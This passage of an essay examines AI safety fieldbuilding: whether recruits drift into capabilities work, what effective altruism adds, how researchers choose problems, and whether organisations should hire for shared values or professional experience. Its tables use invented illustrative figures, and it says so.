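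The link is closer for some companies than for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky was trying to warn people about AI and never ran anything like a fellowship that places graduates in jobs. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to build a company that would take safety more seriously. All three companies began before MATS's first cohort.

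By a rough calculation, one founder could outweigh everyone else. If the 80% and 10% rates held for all 446 MATS alumni, about 357 would be in safety and 45 in capabilities. If one safety researcher offsets ten typical capabilities researchers, the programme's net benefit would equal removing about 3,500 capabilities researchers. An alumnus could cancel all of that by founding a frontier company that would not otherwise have existed and that advanced capabilities as much as 3,500 typical researchers would. With the more generous figure of 100, the company would have to match more than 35,000 researchers.

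A few founders could do a lot of good in the same way. One MATS alumnus, Marius Hobbhahn, started Apollo Research after concluding during the fellowship that nobody was testing models for deception. Even if none of the 446 alumni had founded a harmful frontier company, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 150, because a group this size is too small to measure such rare events. A good record with typical recruits therefore doesn't rule out a disaster caused by an unusual recruit. Bergal accepts that capacity-building can cause harm by empowering people who make things worse.

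Oliver Habryka replied that anyone who counts the harms this broadly has to count the benefits equally broadly. He argued that the same people have a long public record of worrying about AI for altruistic reasons, and now run one of the few places that others turn to when deciding what to do about it. He thought this might outweigh the harm from speeding up AI, but still considered it quite plausible that the overall effect had been negative.

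Bergal was more confident. She thought the world would be worse off without the movement, because it would face the same dangers with less understanding of them. She doubted that the companies had sped up AI so much that without them the world would have had much more time to prepare. Even if they had, she thought new recruits couldn't speed it up by much now, because so much money and talent goes into AI for other reasons. She expected most programmes to add far more to safety than to capabilities.

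Habryka's point about consistent accounting seems right, and it should apply to counterfactuals too. Someone who excuses the movement because Google or another company would have built these systems anyway should also ask whether other people would eventually have started worrying about them. Bergal's claim about future recruits is more convincing than her judgement of the past, since an extra engineer matters less to an industry that has hundreds of thousands than an extra founder did in 2010. But her claim doesn't fully account for founders, because a new company can still find a method that existing ones have missed.

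The history also shows that the pitch itself can lead people into capabilities work. To persuade someone that AI could kill everyone, a recruiter has to persuade them that it could become extraordinarily powerful, possibly soon, and some listeners will decide that they should be the ones to build it. This could happen whether the recruiter talks about people alive today or about the distant future.

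### Whether commitment to EA prevents it

Many of the alleged cases of drift into capabilities work have links to EA, though one might expect recruits who come through EA to resist drift better than people who simply like machine learning. Anthropic drew early money and staff from the movement, and Mechanize, a company that aims to automate jobs, came out of Epoch AI, a research group that EA funders had supported.

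These cases don't show that EA fails to prevent drift into capabilities work, because most of the early field came through EA. Suppose 800 of 1,000 people in the field arrived through EA and 5% of them move to capabilities, compared with 10% of the other 200. EA recruits are then half as likely to move, yet they make up 40 of the 60 people who do. Finding out whether EA makes a difference would require comparing the two rates among recruits with similar skills who started at about the same time. The 8 to 1 figure doesn't do this because it combines all recruits.

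Altruism should help most against the temptation of pay or status. It protects much less against the several arguments that working on capabilities is the altruistic thing to do. Labenz summarized one that people gave for founding Anthropic, which was that useful safety research requires the most advanced models, so somebody who cares about safety has to build them. An engineer who just wants an interesting job doesn't particularly need this argument, but it might persuade a conscientious one to give up a safety job.

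Kidd thinks the argument is much weaker than it used to be. Researchers outside the companies do excellent work on what goes on inside models, using freely available ones that are only slightly behind the best. He makes an exception for some questions, such as how a weaker system can supervise a stronger one, where newer models provide evidence that older ones can't. He thinks the companies are at the frontier mainly to make money. He also suggests a better reason for a safety-minded company to stay close to it: if its model is nearly as good as the best and clearly safer, customers may prefer it, and governments can require its competitors to match it. Someone who accepts this reason could spend a whole career on pretraining without feeling they had left AI safety.

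Habryka judges programmes by the incentives at the places they send people, rather than by what recruits believe. He looks at whether a programme mostly sends people to places where the incentives favour building more powerful AI or gaining personal power. He prefers programmes that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is happening, with some regard for accuracy. He called this the best short version of his view, not a complete rule, and expected organizations within each category to differ a lot.

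A fellowship for journalists who cover AI would probably do well by this standard. MATS is harder to judge, since it has sent people both to independent organizations that test models and to the companies that sell them. A fellowship in Congress would also be hard to judge, because its graduates don't build AI, but political jobs tend to reward people for becoming more influential.

The standard may also be too harsh on some safety teams inside companies. A participant in a debate about lab jobs pointed out that no company wants its model to help terrorists, so commercial incentives sometimes favour safety. The participant thought that who gets hired for safety work matters a good deal at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and somewhat at OpenAI. In their view, much depended on whether a team looked for safety improvements that the company wouldn't resist, or just did whatever the company rewarded.

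## Whether recruits still choose the most important problems

A recruit can spend an entire career in safety work on problems that hardly matter. Avoiding this requires choosing problems by their expected effect on the outcome, and changing course when that estimate changes.

Suppose a new researcher has two ideas. The first is to measure how often chatbots flatter their users, and it has an 80% chance of producing a publishable paper within six months. The second is to find a way to tell whether an AI system much smarter than its testers is lying to them. This idea has only a 5% chance of working, but success would do 40 times as much good as the paper. In expectation, the harder idea is worth two papers (0.05 × 40) and the easier one is worth 0.8 of a paper. The researcher should try the harder one, even though they will probably have nothing to show a future employer. If what they learn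 in six months lowers the chance of success to 1%, the idea is worth only 0.4 of a paper, and they should give it up.

### Which habits need longtermism

EA teaches several habits that help people choose the most important problems. One is scope sensitivity, which means caring about a benefit in proportion to its size. Comparing causes also gets people used to asking what else the same effort could achieve. EA encourages people to switch causes when the answer changes, so leaving global health for AI, or AI for something else, isn't disloyal.

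None of this depends on longtermism, since the researcher's calculation works the same way if only people alive today count. Longtermism has more effect on how people rank disasters. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people can make existential risk a top priority without it, though it adds "scale and weight". A commenter on *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* accepts this but points out that longtermism affects how strongly a funder such as Open Philanthropy favours preventing extinction over preventing lesser catastrophes.

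For example, suppose one project lowers the chance of a disaster that kills 90% of people by one percentage point, and another lowers the chance of extinction by half a percentage point. Among the 8 billion people alive today, the first project saves 72 million in expectation and the second saves 40 million. A longtermist who expects survivors of the first disaster to rebuild, and a trillion people to follow, would credit the second project with another 5 billion lives and choose it.

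In a reply to Zabel's memo on recruiting without EA, a researcher called Vanessa wrote that reducing existential risk from AI was her life's mission, but that she wasn't a longtermist. A disaster that killed 99.99% of people would be about as bad to her as extinction, because she and everyone she loves would still die. In another reply, a commenter objected that the direct pitch blurs the difference between extinction and near-extinction. People recruited by the argument that they and their families might die have just as much reason to worry about a nuclear war that kills nearly everyone, which the recruiters may regard as a distraction.

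In *Tom Barnes's Quick takes*, Barnes (2023) mildly opposed replacing longtermism with talk of catastrophic risks. He thought the change might bring more resources to AI and biosecurity but harm other longtermist projects and the quality of the community's reasoning. Two months earlier, however, he had leaned towards letting AI safety and EA become more separate.

### Koehler's case for EA

Arden Koehler, who runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, has made the fullest case that work on AI still needs EA's habits of thought, in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well* (2025). The piece gives her own view, not her employer's, though her view helps shape her team's strategy. Her premise is that nobody yet knows what will make AI go well. She compares the effort to a startup testing different widgets rather than a factory producing a proven one. People therefore have to keep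 asking whether their work is helping, and if AI progress speeds up, they may have to do so quickly and with little guidance from institutions.

Koehler accepts that research agendas have begun to take shape in some areas, such as the governance of AI chips. But worries about people using AI to seize power surfaced only recently, and researchers are still working out exactly what the problem is.

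Koehler also wants a movement that reasons in explicitly moral terms. AI may force decisions that common sense can't settle, such as whether AI systems should have rights, or whether it would be good for the United States to win the race to AGI. Money, politics and hype will also tempt people away from doing what is right. A moral community can counter these temptations by giving members credit for doing the right thing. Most hospitals do good without talking about morality, and she thinks that works where long experience has shaped people's instincts, but that nobody will have such experience of a world transformed by AI.

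She compared EA with three alternatives, including the School for Moral Ambition, an organization that urges people to do more good with their careers. The table summarizes her judgements, though she cautioned that she doesn't know the other communities deeply.

| Community | Equips people for new problems | Explicitly moral | Produces new moral ideas | Focused on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EA | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Partly |
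| Rationalists | Yes | Less than EA | Yes | Yes |
| AI safety outside EA and rationalism | Unclear | Doubtful | Mostly not | Yes |
| School for Moral Ambition | Perhaps | Yes | Not yet | No |

Koehler believes that AI safety has gained from becoming more professional, because people get on with concrete work instead of constantly returning to first principles. But she thinks this makes them less likely to notice when the work has stopped being worth doing. She also finds the field uneasy about questions where the interests of AI systems might conflict with those of humans. She considered a new movement designed for AI, but thought it would take too long and probably fail. She saw adding more of EA's qualities to the AI safety community as a reasonable alternative.

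Her claim that the field needs people who can change direction is convincing, but her claim that EA produces them has less support. She cites the variety of EA projects and the independent thinking of people who come up through the movement, but a funder with broad interests would also fund a variety of projects. Eli Rose, who funds both kinds of group, replied that people from EA still outperform others in AI safety, for instance at founding useful research agendas. He gave no figures, and a funder motivated by EA may be more likely to find an agenda useful if its founder shares his views.

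Koehler first wrote the memo for a meeting of EA organizers, where one person doubted that teaching the concepts achieves much and suggested that EA helps mainly by attracting people who already think this way and introducing them to one another. If that's right, a standalone AI safety group couldn't make up for dropping EA by adding a session on scope sensitivity to its course. Someone else replied that 80,000 Hours often strengthens an inclination people already have, which would make teaching worthwhile for at least some of them.

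Another attendee thought recruiting without EA might work only for a short time. In the past, people had to be unusual to see early that AI mattered. They no longer have to be, but they may soon face very important questions about what kind of future to create with AI, and EA's way of thinking could matter again.

### "A talent program for Anthropic"

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, told Koehler that EA's work on AI safety had become "a talent program for Anthropic". Koehler had written that EA's methods and goals are constantly up for renegotiation. Elmore answered that Anthropic's agenda is not, and that EA had settled on the wrong answer, which was to get a powerful job at an AI company or otherwise play the game. She said that recruiting more students into today's EA would not teach them to make flexible decisions. When Ben West replied that people from EA still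 did a disproportionate share of the scrappy, unglamorous work, she said that plenty of useful technical work exists elsewhere in theory, but in practice the companies attract people. She thought this also changed EA's culture, because so many of its most talented people end up at those companies.

David Manheim has long worried about EA functioning as a single high-trust community. He agreed with Elmore that belonging to such a community had made people less able to argue over what to do and to oppose the AI companies. A researcher who concludes that a friend's employer is making the world more dangerous has to risk the friendship to say so. This is a weakness in Koehler's argument, since a community can reward members for changing their minds about abstract questions and still make it very hard for them to turn against a friend's employer.

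People who choose the same employer may each have compared the options and agreed, as most doctors agree about vaccines. A better test of whether they are still thinking is what they do when their reasons for joining no longer hold. Suppose 100 people join a company because they expect it to delay any model that fails its safety tests, and the company then releases one anyway. If EA teaches readiness to switch, a larger share of the recruits from EA than of the others should leave, or at least be able to give a new reason for staying.

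### MacAskill on the move to AI safety groups

Two weeks after Koehler's memo appeared, MacAskill argued in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that the movement had gone too far in replacing EA with AI safety. He thought Zabel's advice may have been right in 2022, but that the collapse of FTX and the excitement over AI had since pushed recruiters well beyond it. He thought the shift on campuses from EA groups to AI safety groups was probably a mistake, at least in its extent, though he admitted he didn't know the details of local groups.

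His main reason is that AI raises many problems that AI safety groups rarely cover, such as who might use AI to take power, whether AI systems can suffer, how AI will affect what people believe, and what character companies should give their models. He thinks a recruit who works on one of these will generally do more good than one more technical safety researcher. Technical safety has MATS and other fellowships to train people, and he estimates that some employers offer starting packages of around $1 million a year, including equity. The other areas have almost no fellowships, and some of the work, such as public campaigning, brings low pay and a lot of hostility.

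The argument is stronger for students. The typical group member is about 20 and needs around three years to contribute to AI safety, so a student who joined in 2025 would start contributing in 2028 at the earliest. If dangerous AI arrives before then, the student will be too late to help with alignment. If it arrives much later, there is more time to solve alignment, and the other problems become relatively more important. Georgia Tech's organizers started from a similar estimate and decided to put less effort into advertising to undergraduates. MacAskill would keep recruiting undergraduates but teach them about more problems, since college is one of the few times when people can spend months on big, strange ideas.

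The best objection he had heard was that AI safety is booming, and a campus with only an EA group misses the chance to recruit from the boom. In response, he wanted campuses to have both kinds of group where possible, with shared events. He also wanted the AI safety groups to cover more of the neglected problems. BlueDot had already added AI-enabled coups to the reading list for its AGI strategy course, which he welcomed, though he wanted it to go much further. BlueDot's change also shows that a course can widen its subject without teaching EA.

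MacAskill says that longtermism isn't crucial to most of this if people have an ordinary concern for future generations. But his proposal depends heavily on people being ready to switch areas. The new areas have few jobs, so he expects most people interested in them to do something else for now and move when there is more to do. A recruit who trains for five years as an interpretability researcher may not want to start again in AI welfare, especially for lower pay.

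Nick Laing, who replied to the essay, thought that people who have built up skills and contacts in an area should be careful about giving them up for the next idea, and that EA needs thousands of people to continue what they have started. MacAskill answered that he expects more change in the next two decades than in the last couple of centuries, so today's priorities are very unlikely to stay right throughout. Both points seem sound, and together they suggest that newcomers should do most of the switching, because they have the least to lose.

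People who follow MacAskill's advice may still go to work for AI companies. A 2026 interview, *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, presents the personality of AI models as the most underrated way to improve the future. The companies that train the models have much of the power to decide that personality, so a student who agrees with him might well apply to Anthropic.

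### Learning the same habits from AI

In his 2023 case for AI safety groups, Kuhan Jeyapragasan argued that their programmes teach much of what EA groups teach. Someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI as much as possible has to choose among theoretical research, experiments, policy, advocacy and recruiting, and be willing to switch between them. They also have to separate existential risks from lesser ones, which raises questions about ethics and future people. A group can discuss all of this without calling it effective altruism.

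But he admitted that, in his experience, AI safety groups had put less emphasis on truth-seeking and good reasoning, and that bringing them up felt slightly unnatural. He still thought an organizer could easily explain why they matter, since the subject is confusing and people rarely find out quickly whether they were right. His admission deserves some weight because it went against his own case. Such neglect can easily happen, since a group with seven weeks to teach machine learning will probably cut a session on noticing your own mistakes before one on neural networks.

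AI safety groups also have less reason to ask whether members should work on AI at all. This makes little difference to an employer who needs AI researchers, but it would matter a great deal if another danger became more urgent or AI progress stalled.

### A pitch from the early 2010s

In a reply to Zabel, OllieBase imagined that EAs in the early 2010s had stopped explaining their principles and just told people that the best charities are extremely effective, that donating to them is a huge opportunity, and that this is reason enough to earn a lot and give it away. The movement would have attracted donors, but it might have taken much longer to focus on AI, because its members wouldn't have learned the reasoning that led to it. Jelle Donders made a more general point in the same discussion, that people looking for the most important problem will work on existential risk for as long as it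 is the most important, but people who joined to work on existential risk won't necessarily look for something better.

OllieBase partly conceded Zabel's argument because EA's priorities hadn't changed much recently and many people expected to stay focused on AI. The imagined history, in which EA is a movement of donors to malaria charities, leaves out the rationalists, who were already worried about AI. In that history, EA's money and recruits would probably have been delayed more than the research.

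Not everyone in the field has to keep looking for better problems to work on. David Nash told Zabel that it was valuable for some people to compare existential risks, but that far more people would work on each one. If 50 people in a field of 5,000 compare risks well, and the others listen to them, the field can change direction even if most recruits joined for a simple reason. MacAskill complains that very few people now do this. A recruiter who uses a simple pitch is relying on someone else to train people to compare risks, and EA groups have been doing most of that training.

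### Looking where the light is

Koehler feared that a more professional field would stop asking which work matters. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth claimed that most of the field had already stopped. He compared his colleagues to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but searches for them under a streetlight because he can see there. In his view, most of them work on problems that are easy to make progress on instead of the ones that could decide whether humanity survives.

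Wentworth illustrated this with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob. Alice looks for a way to get an AI system to reveal what it really knows. After a few months she correctly sees that she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other to help a human judge them. He gets small results that Wentworth thinks do nothing for the central problem, but he feels he is making progress and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a whole field, most of those who stay in research will be like Bob. Wentworth also described people who glimpse a hard problem, see nowhere to start, and return to an easier one almost without noticing. They then find a justification, such as the hope that future AI systems will solve the hard part.

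Wentworth blamed EA's recruiting for researchers working on easier problems. He thought student groups brought in ordinary science and engineering undergraduates, when the hard problems need someone with roughly the technical knowledge of a physicist a few years past a doctorate. He did not blame the amount of philosophy EA taught. If Wentworth is right, this is a difficulty for Koehler's view, because people who came through EA, and had presumably heard of scope sensitivity, still ended up on the easier problems.

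A reply from MATS disputed his facts. Only about 20% of fellows in the previous four or so cohorts had been undergraduates, and student groups ranked sixth among the main sources of applicants. This weakens his account of who the recruits are, though the example of Alice and Bob would work equally well if they had doctorates.

Others disputed his view of the research. A later reviewer of the essay wrote that much of what he called searching under the streetlight was "correct prioritization by tractability". That could be right by the definition of prioritization used here, since an easier problem is the better choice when the harder one is unlikely enough to be solved. The researcher with two ideas should try the harder one if it has a 5% chance of success and the easier one if that chance is only 1%, but nobody can measure that difference for a problem no one has solved. Theorists also disagree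 about which problems are hard. Another commenter thought researchers had wasted about as much effort persisting with doomed approaches as choosing easy ones.

Leo Gao pointed out that most work in many fields is poor and a few people do good work anyway. Wentworth answered that in alignment the poor work also attracts the most followers. He made an exception for interpretability, where he thought 90% of the work was also poor but the field was less inclined to reward the wrong work. He thought interpretability might plausibly solve the central problems if the world had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

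### Philosophy or funding

If Wentworth is even partly right, it is important to know whether recruits choose easier problems because of their beliefs or because of what others reward. The invented figures below show how both could matter. In each case, 100 newcomers start on either a hard problem or an easy one, and funders renew the grants of those who have results. The renewal rate for people working on the easy problem is always 80%.

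| Start on the hard problem | Renewed on the hard problem | Still funded on hard and easy | Share on the hard problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 5 and 40 | 11% |
| 70 | 10% | 7 and 24 | 23% |
| 50 | 40% | 20 and 40 | 33% |
| 70 | 40% | 28 and 24 | 54% |

In the second row, recruits care more about important problems, and in the third, funders are more patient. With these numbers, patient funders help more than recruits who care more, but the two together help most. The table counts everyone who loses funding as a loss, although some of them, like Alice, will have been right to stop.

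Some replies to Wentworth supported the funding explanation. One researcher said they had kept trying to produce paper after paper for longer than they otherwise would have, because short grants required visible progress. Another commenter hoped to fund some new researchers to explore for one or two years without having to reapply after six months. Someone else recalled that people used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and they had to eat and have friends, so they would work on something else they could get funded. These people seem to have known which problems they considered important, so more philosophy would not obviously have helped them.

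Mentors also influence which problems recruits work on, since MATS fellows usually work on something close to their mentor's interests. Few fellowships exist for anything except research, which Clay criticized, and this limits recruits' choices even earlier. Even a recruit from an EA group with excellent judgement about priorities could have little chance to use it until the fellowship ends.

Fellowships could find out what determines recruits' choice of problems by asking each applicant which problem they would choose if funding and mentorship were not constraints, then checking what they are working on two years later. Among fellows with the same mentor, those from EA should choose differently from the others if philosophy makes the difference, and similarly if mentors do, whatever they wanted at the start. To test the effect of funding, a funder could randomly give equally promising applicants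 either six months or two years of support. If those with two years stay with harder problems, whether or not they came through EA, short grants are probably pushing researchers away from those problems.

Someone would still have to judge which problems are important, and Wentworth and his critics would rate the same research proposals very differently. A panel that included both could rate them without knowing who wrote them, and report where its members disagreed. It could start with the research plans that MATS required from its fellows in 2023.

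## Hiring for shared values or for professional skill

Many AI safety organizations want "value-aligned" staff. Sometimes this means that a candidate belongs to the effective altruism movement, and sometimes only that they care whether the project succeeds. An employer who hasn't decided which of these a job requires may reject a good accountant because they aren't part of the movement.

Value-aligned hiring means selecting staff partly for agreement with an organization's moral aims or its view of the risk. Professional hiring means selecting them for skill and experience, with no test of agreement beyond ordinary commitment to the job. The table distinguishes five things employers may mean by value alignment. The people in the middle column are invented.

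| Part of value alignment | Who could lack it and still do good work | How an employer might test it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying as an EA | A researcher who fears AI but finds comparing causes pointless | Questions about EA events and ideas |
| Sharing the employer's moral aims | An engineer who cares only about people alive today, working for longtermists | Essays and interviews |
| Agreeing about the size of AI risk | A security expert who worries about stolen models and doubts extinction | Questions that ask applicants to rank risks |
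| Commitment to the mission | A bookkeeper who likes accurate accounts and pleasant colleagues | Past choices, such as unpaid work or a pay cut |
| Trustworthiness with secrets | Nobody, if the job involves secrets | References and security clearance |

Whether an applicant identifies as an EA is probably the least useful thing to test. Someone who had been on the hiring side of several searches at EA organizations wrote on the EA Forum that "are they an EA?" had been a fairly important question. They wondered what an animal charity should do about an applicant who cared passionately about animals but saw no point in EA's way of comparing causes. If the job is to help animals, the charity should presumably hire them. The label is also a poor guide to a person's priorities, as AE Studio's survey suggested.

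Agreement about AI risk is more relevant, but it is hard to decide which views to accept. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 experts, many of whom thought the main threat was a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to this and other standard views than expected. An employer who insisted on the standard view would therefore reject some experts. Asking candidates to explain two opposing views fairly, and to say what would change their minds, would test whether they understand the risk without requiring a particular conclusion.

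### What employers ask for

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, seems to hire mainly for professional skill. It says on its careers page that it wants researchers, engineers, policy analysts and operators "from a wide range of backgrounds". One of its adverts, reposted in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, lists all the selection criteria for the interviews, as Civil Service rules require. None of these criteria would let an interviewer favour a candidate for being a longtermist.

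The same advert shows how to test trustworthiness without asking about values. Applicants need Security Clearance, which requires at least two years of UK residence, and must be willing to undergo Developed Vetting, a more intrusive check. UK AISI says in *Expression of Interest*, a 2026 advert for its cyber team, that it may use AI tools to prioritize applications against published criteria, but that people make every decision.

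UK AISI has a mission, and an applicant who cares about it will presumably do better in an interview. The institute says in *Frontier Research Engineer, Security* that it exists because governments are critical for advanced AI going well. Engineers who worry about extinction and engineers who worry about bank fraud can both agree with that.

Coefficient Giving says more about the outlook it wants, expecting every hire to demonstrate four operating values, including inclusiveness. It also uses work tests that hide the applicant's identity. In *Coefficient Giving is hiring Research Fellows and Strategy Fellows*, it looks for open reasoning, good judgment and a willingness to move to whatever work is most important. Koehler hopes EA will teach these habits, but an applicant could show most of them in a work test without having heard of EA.

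How much an applicant needs to know depends on the job. Coefficient Giving advertised one post on its AI teams that required no technical experience. Another, chief of staff for a team preparing for AGI to arrive soon, called for more "context on AI futurism". It wants a recruiter to be excited about its work in every cause area and to know enough to deal with the people in each, so someone who cared only about AI might not qualify.

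In *Our approach to recruiting a strong team*, Coefficient Giving's recruiting lead says the funder advertises jobs widely and puts unusual effort into evaluating candidates. An earlier version by Open Philanthropy says it paid people to try out work tests and sometimes went through several versions of a test in a year. It accepted that some good candidates would take other offers while they waited. The delay probably favours people who have savings or are committed enough to the mission to wait.

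Smaller organizations rely more on people they know. Alex Altair, who had been choosing members for his new research team, Dovetail, told Transformer that a stranger's application meant "now I have to vet you", while hiring someone familiar was much easier. His preference is understandable for a researcher with no personnel department, but it favours people from EA and AI safety circles as effectively as asking about their beliefs would, even if he doesn't want to test anyone's values.

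People from outside AI safety can still get jobs in the field. Joping Chai, people and operations manager at Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, previously worked for a consultancy, an online shopping company and Singapore's public service. However, *AI Safety Needs Generalists*, the notice for a 2026 panel she took part in, says that people still get such jobs mostly through referrals and "ecosystem fluency".

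Frontier AI companies especially need employees they can trust. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites an analysis in which nearly half of the AI company jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills. A company needs to know that anyone with access to the files that make up its best model won't copy them. Concern about extinction doesn't guarantee that. An employee who becomes convinced that the company is endangering everyone may be more likely to leak a secret than a colleague who has never thought about the danger, and could be right to do so.

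### When an employer has to rely on people's aims

A foundation that hires someone to reduce extinction risk can't check whether their work reduced it, the way a homeowner can check whether a builder's wall is straight. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal (here, the employer) relies on an agent (the employee) who has their own aims and knows more about what they are doing. The employer can pay for results, supervise closely, or hire someone who wants the same outcome. Paying for results requires a way to measure them, and close supervision defeats the purpose of hiring someone for their judgement.

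An organization that hires a grantmaker can check whether grantees spent the money on research, but may never learn whether it was the right research. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for Coefficient's AI teams, says that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year and would also look for people to found new projects. A member of the technical team writes in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that a grantmaker who wants to prioritize an area has a good chance of making a lot of work happen there.

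A simple model shows how this affects hiring. Let s be a candidate's skill, and let d be the share of the job that depends on decisions the employer can't specify or check. Let a measure how well the candidate's own decisions serve the employer's aims, from 1 (perfectly) through 0 (not at all) to negative numbers (they do harm). The value of hiring the candidate is then

s × (1 − d + d × a)

In an invented example, an experienced manager from outside the field has a skill of 10 but scores 0.3 on aims, mainly because she would choose respectable projects that hardly affect the risk. A less experienced candidate from inside the field has a skill of 7 and scores 0.9 on aims.

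| Job | Share that depends on unchecked decisions (d) | Value of the outsider | Value of the insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the payroll | 0.1 | 9.3 | 6.9 |
| Managing a research programme | 0.4 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Setting the organization's strategy | 0.8 | 4.4 | 6.4 |

The outsider is much better than the insider at running payroll and much worse at setting strategy, though her skill is the same in both jobs. The insider becomes the better choice once a little under half of the job depends on decisions nobody can check.

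Skill can even make a hire more harmful. If the outsider scored −0.5 on aims, her value as a strategist would be −2, and a less capable person with the same aims would do less damage. Mechanize is an example of able people taking what they learned at Epoch AI in a direction its funders may not like.

The insider's advantage also depends on the employer having judged aims correctly. If the insider had merely learned what to say, and really scored 0.5 on aims, his value as a strategist would fall to 4.2, slightly below the outsider's. And if the outsider scored low because she didn't yet understand the problem, a few months of learning might raise her score above about 0.56, at which point she would be better than the insider at setting strategy too. So it matters a great deal whether outsiders disagree with an organization's aims or just haven't learned enough about AI risk to pursue them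 well.

### Cohen's case for experience

Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student in AI safety, made the opposite case in *Against EA Community Received Wisdom on Practical Sociological Questions*, which he wrote after FTX collapsed. He put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10% and thought highly of several leading EA philosophers. He didn't mind EAs trusting their own reasoning in philosophy, but he thought they should accept the conventional answer to practical questions about how people work together, which many others have tried hard to answer.

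The conventional approach is to hire for experience. Cohen argued that companies with poor hiring criteria lose out to companies with better ones, so we can learn what works from the survivors. Those companies value a strong track record, especially for important jobs. They also hire plenty of people who have no philosophical commitment to maximizing profits, and this works out fine.

The comparison with companies is weaker for jobs with a lot of discretion. Companies also care about the aims of people in these jobs, but they can measure their profits and often give senior managers shares, which partly aligns the managers' aims with the owners'. A charity that works on extinction risk has no equivalent way to reward its director for preventing a catastrophe, so it has to look for people who already share its aims.

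Cohen is most convincing about jobs with little discretion. A friend of his, who was looking for a personal assistant for his boss, had focused on finding someone who shared the boss's philosophical commitments and had not thought to look for someone with 20 years' experience. A good assistant keeps the boss from missing flights, and the boss will soon notice if the assistant fails to do so.

Cohen also claimed that fraud at FTX would probably not have occurred if its officers had included "grown-ups". One respondent cited Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling, who had long careers in business before the fraud at Enron, and Alex Mashinsky, an experienced businessman whose cryptocurrency company, Celsius, also failed. Experience may prevent some of the mistakes that people commit fraud to hide, but it doesn't make people honest. FTX reflects even worse on hiring for shared values, since Bankman-Fried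 had publicly promoted EA for years.

The same reply gave hiring data, which are rare in this debate. Its author had advertised for a copywriter at the Centre for Effective Altruism, and about 200 people applied. About 60% had weak track records and no EA experience, 30% had weak records and some EA experience, and 10% had good records, with or without EA experience. He chose a professional from outside the movement, who did excellent work. He thought other organizations had many inexperienced EAs because small charities get few applications from experienced people, who can be choosy and cost a lot.

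Others thought ideology played a bigger part. One had spoken to staff at the Centre and at Open Philanthropy who complained that their employers were too intent on hiring EAs for jobs that didn't seem to need one, in areas such as events and finance. Other staff defended the practice. A rejected applicant said the Centre had called his experience a perfect fit but turned him down for not being "tightly value aligned". The hiring manager disputed this and said the applicant was free to publish the whole rejection email. The applicant didn't publish it because he wanted to avoid a drawn-out public argument, so readers couldn't judge for themselves.

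### Colleagues who trust one another too much

Cohen worried about deference as well as inexperience. In his account, somebody writes a blog post with an intuitive argument, others call it worth looking into, and soon people are doing research that assumes the argument is correct. He thought AI safety researchers had accepted false claims this way because they had largely given up on peer review, in which technically skilled people outside the community try to find mistakes. Hiring from the same community brings in more people who already believe those claims.

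Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient, later made a similar argument about the field's insularity. METR's founder and several of its researchers had come from frontier companies, and other staff had come from Coefficient, 80,000 Hours and another funder with EA ties. Transformer argued that when funders and researchers share offices, homes and relationships, a few ideas can dominate and people may mistake groupthink for truth. Its example was the surge of interest in what goes on inside models. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed the surge on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and sympathetic grantmakers. University language researchers complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. One experienced hire from their field could prevent that kind of waste.

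An independent colleague can help an organization a great deal. Suppose an organization's strategy has a serious flaw, and each of its five managers has a 20% chance of noticing it. If they all think alike and defer to one another, they will either all notice it or all miss it.

| Managers | Chance that somebody notices the flaw |
|---|---|
| Five who think alike | 20% |
| Four who think alike, and one independent | 36% |
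| Three who think alike, and two independent | 49% |
| Five independent | 67% |

The first independent manager helps most, which is encouraging for an organization that can attract only one. But she needs to understand the work well enough to have that 20% chance, and the others need to listen to her. An anonymous commenter on a later Transformer article wrote that outsiders at these organizations who didn't "subscribe to the doom thinking" were made to feel crazy or ostracized. This is only one comment, but an employer who hires a critic and then ostracizes her will get very little criticism.

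Some readers who replied in Transformer thought the insularity article was unfair. One called most of the critique "a few years out of date", because fieldbuilding organizations now recruit outside EA and BlueDot advertises on LinkedIn. Another pointed to UK AISI's efforts to involve academics, including a £15 million grant programme through which it could fund only half of the projects it wanted to. A third argued that every fast-moving field forms a bubble, and that interfering with it would stop progress. The first two replies are good evidence that the field recruits more widely than it did, but much weaker evidence about who gets the senior jobs, where an independent opinion would matter most.

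### Experienced people who can't find a way in

In 2026, two people trying to move from management careers into AI safety published what they had learned from seven interviews with people who run AI safety organizations and a written reply from another. They then interviewed 25 more people, including 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field. These professionals had worked for an average of 15 years in fields such as law, government and technology. Thirteen people described the move as the most complicated of their careers.

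One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included a work trial and two tests that took eight hours in total. A commenter on the interviews with more than 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid for AI safety. The commenter replied that public health staff constantly have to make decisions about new problems without enough information.

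Questions about values often test whether someone knows the community. Five of the people on the hiring side described questions about events attended, programmes completed or the right vocabulary. A civil servant who has been seriously worried about AI for a year could easily fail these, while a student who isn't especially worried but has been to three conferences could pass. Written answers have also become a poor guide to applicants, since a language model can write them.

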